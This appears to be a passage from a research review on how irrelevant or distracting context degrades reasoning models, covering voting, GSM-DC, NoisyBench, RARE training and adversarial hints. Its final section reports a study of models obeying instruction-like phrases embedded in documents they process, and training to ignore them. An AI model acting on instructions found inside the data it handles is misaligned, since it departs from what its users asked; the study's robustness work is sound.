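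However, most of the models failed before they reached nine disks, where the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing a response that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may have happened in some cases, but it doesn't explain illegal moves in the middle of a list, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the models typically made a wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 50 of 255.

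Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models knew the method. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it doesn't test whether a model can carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

Lawsen also correctly objects that the study counted unsolvable versions of the River Crossing puzzle as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out the same flaw. Removing these cases wouldn't eliminate the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

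### How much voting can recover

When no one can check the answers, a general-purpose model can still use extra computation by voting: it answers several times and returns the most common answer. Suppose it answers a noisy question nine times, and each answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that at least five are right is

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), for *k* from 5 to 9, which is about 0.73.

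Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 73%. If the model instead always ignores the distractor on 60% of questions and always makes the same error because of it on the other 40%, all nine answers to any question agree. Voting then gives 60% accuracy, the same as a single answer, but uses nine times the compute.

Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question nine times, with a 0.4 chance of being right each time. If the distractor makes all the wrong answers the same, the majority is right 27% of the time. If the wrong answers are all different, two right answers are enough to win, and voting succeeds 93% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the problems in a difficult science test. But on GSM-IC, voting over twenty answers recovered much of the accuracy lost to irrelevant sentences,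 so the wrong answers there can't all have been the same.

A model's accuracy on noisy input can improve while the gap between its clean and noisy accuracy grows. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right on clean input and 60% on noisy input, taking a majority vote over nine independent answers raises accuracy to 90% and 73%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 17.

Whether voting helps general-purpose models more than reasoning models depends on how often each kind of model repeats the same wrong answer. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five tests without added noise. Each model answered every question eight times, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model on MATH-500. Counting only questions that both modes got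 wrong at least twice left nine possible comparisons, and the probability rose in all of them.

This makes voting less useful on questions that a thinking model struggles with, but there are fewer of them. On average, fewer than half the answers were right on 14% of questions with thinking on, compared with 37% with it off. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

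The pattern may differ when the input is noisy. In Akimitsu's experiment, an irrelevant passage made answers slightly more repetitive in models with no reasoning mode and slightly less repetitive in models that reason by default.

### An experiment that would isolate training

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would train two versions of one base model on the same problems, one to reason at length and the other to give short answers. They would then test each version on clean and noisy input, with both a short and a long token budget, which gives eight accuracies. The invented numbers below show why all eight are necessary.

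| Version | Short budget: clean / noisy (%) | Noise gap (points) | Long budget: clean / noisy (%) | Noise gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 60 / 45 | 15 | 70 / 62 | 8 |
| With reasoning training | 68 / 53 | 15 | 82 / 74 | 8 |

At equal token budgets, the two versions have the same noise gap, so the drop from 15 points to 8 comes entirely from the extra computation. Many published comparisons in effect compare the top left of this table with the bottom right, which here would make the drop look like an effect of training.

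A model without reasoning training won't use thousands of tokens just because the long budget allows it. The researchers could take a vote among several of its answers, or make it continue a single answer, and should report both because the results may differ. They should also set the output limit well above what either version needs, and count truncated answers and refusals separately. Grading the reasoning traces would also help. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that altered prompts lowered the quality of models' reasoning, and concludes that reasoning reduces the effect of such changes mainly when they haven't damaged the reasoning itself.

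The experiment would need a lot of data. With 1,000 problems, one answer per problem and accuracies near 70%, the difference between two noise gaps has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the four sets of answers are independent. The researchers could then reliably detect a difference of about 8 points but not a much smaller one. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two models trained the same way may differ by chance.

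### The studies that come closest

The study of distracting pictures tested one base model and five reasoning-tuned versions of it, but it didn't match token budgets, and different research groups trained the versions on different data. *MemoReason* (2026) makes a similar comparison for text, testing the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B on questions about real facts and on matching questions about invented ones, where memory can't help. The Think version was 15.0 points more accurate on the real facts and 12.6 on the invented ones, so its accuracy dropped 2.4 points more than the Instruct version's when the facts were invented. However, invented facts aren't noise, because they replace the information in the question rather than adding to it.

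The Instruct version is also a poor stand-in for a model without reasoning training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the model's developers started from an early Think checkpoint already trained on worked reasoning, then trained it further on examples with the reasoning removed. The comparison therefore probably understates the effect of reasoning training.

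*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* tests models with noise and with a tight token limit, before and after reinforcement learning. But the starting models were already distilled from R1, so the comparison measures the effect of further reasoning training on models that already had some.

| Study | Same base model | With and without reasoning training | Different budgets | Noisy input |
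|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in pictures |
| *MemoReason* | Yes | Partly | Only for another model | No |
| *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* | Yes | No, only more or less of it | Yes | Yes |
| Nie and colleagues | Yes | No, thinking on or off | Yes | No |
| Althoubi | Yes, for the Qwen3 pairs | No, thinking on or off | Yes, by voting | No |

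The Olmo 3 family already includes most of the models needed for the experiment. Besides Think and Instruct, it has RL-Zero models, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model without training on worked examples first. Comparing these with the base model would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning much better than comparing Think with Instruct. However, the base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it might fail some questions just because it answers in the wrong format. A fair test would still require a version trained on the same problems with short answers.

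## Can training teach a model to ignore noise?

Training can teach a model to ignore noise, at least when the training problems contain noise. In one experiment, a small model trained on clean arithmetic problems lost 46 points of accuracy when the test problems contained irrelevant statements, while a copy trained on problems full of such statements lost only 4. Reinforcement learning on noisy problems also helps, even when it rewards only the right answer. It is less clear whether ordinary reasoning training, which uses clean problems, makes models easier to distract or just does little to prevent distraction.

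### The clean-data hypothesis

Much reasoning training uses school and competition problems in which almost every sentence matters. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why this might leave a weakness. The model answers the same problem several times, and each answer *i* gets an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a problem mentions an irrelevant price, and two of the model's eight answers are wrong because they use it. The six right answers each get an advantage of 0.58 and the two wrong ones each get −1.73, so training makes the model less likely to use the price. If the problem contains no irrelevant price, the reward can't discourage this mistake because no answer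 can make it.

The weak form of the hypothesis is that clean training gives a model no direct practice in discarding text. The strong form adds that clean training teaches a bad habit, because using every number in a clean problem is usually right. Wang and colleagues suspected something like this in their study of agents, but they didn't test it. Ordinary problem sets may not be completely clean. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, reports an average of 0.21 naturally occurring distractors per training problem, compared with 2.7 in its noisy test problems.

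Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few direct tests, described in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They further trained models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 ordinary mathematics questions, using either standard reinforcement learning or a version that made wrong answers less likely without reinforcing right ones. They then tested the models on two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, with and without noise modelled on the many-example attacks against o1. The table averages the two competitions.

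| Model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | With noise (%) | Noise gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None added | 45.8 | 38.5 | 7.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Standard | 53.7 | 42.4 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Wrong answers only | 51.9 | 45.4 | 6.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None added | 69.0 | 42.6 | 26.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Standard | 69.7 | 44.4 | 25.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Wrong answers only | 70.0 | 45.6 | 24.3 |

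Standard training on clean problems raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on noisy problems, but raised its accuracy on clean ones twice as much. The damage from noise grew on all four measures. This fits the weak form of the hypothesis, in which skills learned on clean problems carry over only partly to noisy ones, but not a version in which clean training makes models worse at noisy problems. In the 7B model, the gap between clean and noisy accuracy hardly changed, which supports neither form.

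The results from training on wrong answers are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because that training also used only clean problems. Mu and colleagues suggest that reinforcing right answers concentrates a model on solutions that suit the training data, while suppressing wrong answers leaves it more flexible. If so, robustness may depend on how a developer uses the reward as well as on what the training problems contain.

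### Training on problems with controlled distractors

The hypothesis gets stronger support from a much simpler setting. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a benchmark of arithmetic problems that a program builds from graphs. Each node is a quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The program picks a path that leads to the answer, attaches extra nodes that the path doesn't need, and turns everything into sentences. In one problem, an arts campus has 3 supermarkets, a science park has one more market than that, and the question is how many the science park has. An irrelevant sentence relates the numbers of two kinds of shop on an engineering campus.

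The program has the correct path, so it can vary the number of distractors without changing the solution and check every step of a model's work. A solution passes only if every equation is correct and uses only quantities that the model has already defined.

Yang and colleagues first tested six general-purpose models on problems that need two to five steps. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final answers were right more often, because a model can reach the right number through faulty working. The researchers also fit a power law, in which the error rate is proportional to the number of distractors raised to some exponent. They report an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta at five steps. That exponent doesn't fit these figures, because it would make errors 3.8 times as common with fifteen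 distractors as with one, and they rose only from 57% to 81%.

They then trained five copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems with worked solutions of up to 15 steps. The copies differed in how many distractors their training problems contained. The table gives the share of solutions with every step correct.

| Training problems | Up to 15 steps: clean (%) | With distractors (%) | Noise gap (points) | 16–22 steps: clean (%) | With distractors (%) |
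|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | 35.9 | 46.0 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few distractors | 67.3 | 64.8 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many distractors | 82.3 | 78.0 | 4.4 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture of the three levels | 78.1 | 73.2 | 4.9 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on noisy problems without reducing accuracy on clean ones. In the clean training set, every statement was part of the solution, so the model could succeed by working through all of them. The strong form of the hypothesis predicts this habit, which would explain the 46-point loss.

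The copy trained with few distractors had the smallest gap between clean and noisy scores, but it scored 13 points lower on noisy problems than the copy trained with many. Its gap was small partly because it did worse on clean problems. On problems longer than any in training, the benefit of training with distractors shrank to about 5 points, so learning what to ignore did little to help the model reason through longer problems.

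The results of this experiment may not apply to commercial reasoning models. Yang and colleagues trained a single model with one billion parameters on templated sentences, by having it copy worked solutions. A larger model has seen plenty of irrelevant text before its reasoning training starts, and reinforcement learning may not erase what it learned from that text.

### Search guided by a step-scoring model

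Yang and colleagues also tried to improve the trained models' answers by adding a search at answer time. The trained model generated several possible next steps, a second model scored each partial solution, and the search continued from those with the highest scores. They had trained the scoring model on solutions to which they had added irrelevant quantities and arithmetic mistakes, so that it could learn to give these errors lower scores.

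On noisy problems of up to 15 steps, the search added between 0.5 and 4.3 percentage points. On longer problems it added between 2.6 and 6.3, and the copy trained with many distractors rose from 18.6% to 24.2%. On the shorter problems, the search barely helped the copy trained on clean problems, which rose from 35.9% to 36.4%, perhaps because that model seldom generated a good step for the search to choose. The search also used more computation than a single answer, and Yang and colleagues didn't compare it with a majority vote that used the same amount.

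### NoisyBench and its seven reasoning models

In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues worked with larger models and much more varied noise, using questions from 11 existing datasets:

- three in which the model answers questions from documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique)
- three that test reasoning (BBEH-Mini, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond)
- three that test what they call alignment, of which two concern self-awareness and survival instinct and one, BBQ, concerns social bias
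- two in which the model uses tools to serve airline or retail customers

Lee and colleagues used far more noise than GSM-IC. They assigned each question 100 random documents or 20 random chat histories, and most of the distractors exceed 12,000 tokens. The hard negatives for the three document datasets came from the original benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest.

The table uses the ordinary average of the 11 published scores because the harmonic mean inflates some of the losses, including the headline drop of about 80%.

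| Model | Clean average | Loss with random documents | Loss with random chats | Loss with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 15% | 13% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 13% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 8% | 17% | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 14% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 22% | 18% | 36% |
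| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 25% | 23% | 45% |

Even on this more lenient measure, every model lost at least a fifth of its score to hard negatives. The four stronger models lost less than the three weaker ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best on clean input, lost the most of the four. When Lee and colleagues presented the paper for ICLR 2026, they kept the 80% figure but changed the subtitle from "How Reasoning Models Fail" to "How Test-Time Reasoning Fails".

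Lee and colleagues chose not to test general-purpose models, arguing that recent models increasingly reason by default. NoisyBench therefore can't show whether reasoning training makes the losses larger or smaller, and neither can the Robust Reasoning Benchmark.

Lee and colleagues also describe some of the results as "emergent misalignment", mainly because scores on BBQ, a set of social bias questions, fell so far. With hard negatives, R1's score dropped from 93.0 to 33.7. But it stayed at 100 on both other alignment tests, so a simpler explanation is that the added passages misled it about the BBQ questions. In another test, random documents raised the share of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused from 38% to 49%.

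Tools such as a document retriever and a calculator improved the models' results on clean input but worsened them on noisy input. According to Lee and colleagues, the agents relied too heavily on their tools, and noise led them to call the retriever repeatedly, which brought in more irrelevant text.

### Answer length, similarity and attention

Lee and colleagues ran several analyses to find out why the distractors do harm. In one, they sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity, and found that models reason for longer and do worse when the distractor resembles the question. Each group mixes all three kinds of noise, and the most similar groups presumably contain most of the hard negatives. Some of the trend may therefore be due to the content of the hard negatives rather than their similarity to the question.

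They make a better case that the length of the added text isn't the cause. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers, and combining several kinds of noise at the same total length did more damage than any single kind.

They ranked five answers to each question by length, as Gema and colleagues had done. On clean input, longer answers were better on Musique and the retail task and worse on BBQ and BBEH-Mini. With hard negatives, longer answers were worse on every benchmark. Answer length varied naturally in this comparison, so confusion may have made the answers both longer and worse.

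The models also became less certain as Lee and colleagues raised the number of hard negatives from zero to ten. But the uncertainty measure uses only the ten least certain tokens in each answer. A longer answer has more tokens to draw those ten from, so the measure can rise just because the answers are longer.

In the attention analysis, which used Gema and colleagues' counting questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking paid much more attention to the distractor when it got a question wrong than when it got one right. This is consistent with attention to distractors causing errors, but a model that has already gone wrong may also keep returning to the distractor. In the experiments with typing errors, restoring normal attention alone usually made the results worse.

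### Fine-tuning, outcome rewards and RARE

Lee and colleagues built a separate dataset, NoisyInstruct, for training. Some of its questions stand alone, and others come with a distractor, a hint, or both. A hint gives relevant background without containing the answer. They compared three ways of training on this data.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce a given answer together with the helpful reference. Outcome-reward training uses GRPO, with a second model judging the final answers. The third method adds a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model must copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge compares this with the actual helpful reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The model therefore still earns some reward if it finds the right reference but makes an arithmetic error, and earns less than the full reward if it guesses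 the right answer from the wrong reference.

The table again uses the ordinary average of the 11 scores.

| Model | Noise | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 46.6 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 43.0 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 36.2 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
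| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chats | 37.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 52.6 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chats | 53.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Training with outcome rewards alone raised eight of the nine averages, and the overall gain was 3.3 points. It didn't make the models immune to noise, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it fails to ensure robustness. It also raised Qwen3-4B's scores on the paper's harmonic means, by 7% with random documents, 13% with random chats and 28% with hard negatives. Adding RARE raised all nine averages, for a further overall gain of 2.3 points, so the outcome reward accounts for more than half of the total gain. Both gains were small for the 30B model.

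One of the paper's most striking results appears to be a mistake. Lee and colleagues report that RARE raised Qwen3-4B's average with random documents from 35.7 to 55.5, a gain of 55%. The 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.7, which would be a gain of 25%. Their arithmetic mean is 51.0, so confusing the two means doesn't explain the reported 55.5.

A bigger concern is that the Qwen models' baselines differ between the benchmark and training results. Untrained Qwen3-4B scored 60.0 on AIME 2025 with random documents in the benchmark results, but in the training results it starts at 18.7 and reaches only 28.8 with RARE. Some difference in set-up must have lowered its scores in the training experiments, and part of the improvement may be recovery from that. The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are more trustworthy because its starting scores are the same in both places. With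 hard negatives, RARE raised its score from 26.8 to 42.4, not far below the untrained model's clean average of 48.5.

Scores on clean input also rose, although Lee and colleagues show this only in a chart. The improvement under noise is therefore partly a general improvement, and the noise gap must have narrowed by less than the noisy scores rose. To measure how much the distractors in training contributed, they would have needed to train another version of each model on the same questions without distractors. That comparison would also have tested the clean-data hypothesis. During training, however, RARE reduced the share of reasoning traces that followed a distractor, which suggests that the models learned at least some filtering. This filtering also seems to have carried over to longer noise, since the training prompts were limited to 4,096 tokens.

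Fine-tuning lowered the Qwen models' averages by 27% to 40%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older skills. For the distilled model, fine-tuning did better than they suggest. It improved the ordinary average in two of the three conditions, but with random documents a small drop on the retail task, from 1.7 to 1.1, pulled the harmonic mean down. Fine-tuning also worked in GSM-DC and against inserted tasks, so the failure here may be due more to this data than to the method. Different prompts and three automatic methods for rewriting the context helped little.

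### Distractors that adapt to the model

A fixed set of distractors may stop being useful once a model has learned to ignore them. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore had one model play two roles. The adversary writes a plausible but misleading hint for a mathematics problem, and the reasoner tries to solve the problem with and without it. The adversary's reward is how much the hint lowers the reasoner's success rate. If the reasoner solves a problem on seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 0.5. Problems that the model can't solve even without a hint bring little reward, so the adversary learns to look for problems where a hint can change the outcome.

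This training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on seven clean mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 58.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same budget raised it to 52.1%. Hints written in advance, even by the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, helped less than hints that changed with the model. One possible reason for the gain on clean problems is that a misleading hint can turn a problem the model always solves into one it sometimes fails. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong, which Mu and colleagues found was true of more than half the problems in two popular training sets.

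The evidence on robustness is weaker. Across three tests with irrelevant text, the model's average loss fell from 10.5 to 8.1. Most of that gain came from general-knowledge questions, and the loss on school arithmetic didn't improve (3.0 before and 3.1 after). Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also left ordinary reinforcement learning out of this comparison, so some of the improvement might have come from training on clean problems alone.

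Difficult distractors also seem to make better training material for document search. *LongTraceRL* (2026) compares training sets that have the same questions and useful passages but different distractors. Documents that a search agent had come across while working on the question worked better as distractors than random documents or the results of a single search. Like RARE, *ARMOR* (2026) rewards more than the final answer. Its model has to decide whether it needs to look anything up and then sort the documents it finds into useful, inconsequential and irrelevant ones.

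Some other recent work on "noise" in reinforcement learning addresses different problems. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) deals with training data in which answers labeled correct are wrong. *DenoiseRL* (2026) puts the noise in the reasoning by making the model continue from the first part of a failed solution. It leaves the question alone because changing the question would usually change its answer. This is a good reason not to alter the numbers in a problem, but GSM-IC and GSM-DC show that researchers can add text to a question without affecting the answer.

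Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, also started models from a faulty step. Qwen3-4B solved 20% of such problems before training, 19% after reinforcement learning on clean problems, and 24% after training that included faulty steps. They conclude that clean training makes models more susceptible to errors. But the test had 100 problems, so the drop from 20% to 19% is a single problem, and the 5-point gap between the two kinds of training could easily be chance too.

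### Text that resembles an instruction

Ordinary documents often contain phrases that look like instructions, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would carry out a task on such a document without obeying these phrases. Each document contained three, and a response passed only if it ignored all three, did the task correctly and kept the right format.

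Larger models did worse. With thinking off, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66% for the 0.6B model to 38% for the 235B model. This is probably because a stray phrase only does harm if the model recognises it as an instruction, and larger models are better at that. By contrast, Lee and colleagues had found that larger Qwen3 models were generally more robust to the distractors in NoisyBench. Turning thinking on made Qwen3 models of up to about 32B parameters less robust, but it improved all three models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token.

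Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 documents. The reward was the share of the five requirements that a response met, so three-fifths of it depended directly on ignoring the stray phrases. The pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the instruction and the document came in the same message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the instruction came in the system prompt, which the training hadn't included. Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose by less than a point, so the model hadn't improved simply by following instructions less often. However, the training and test documents came from the same generator, so it's unclear how well the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of stray instructions.
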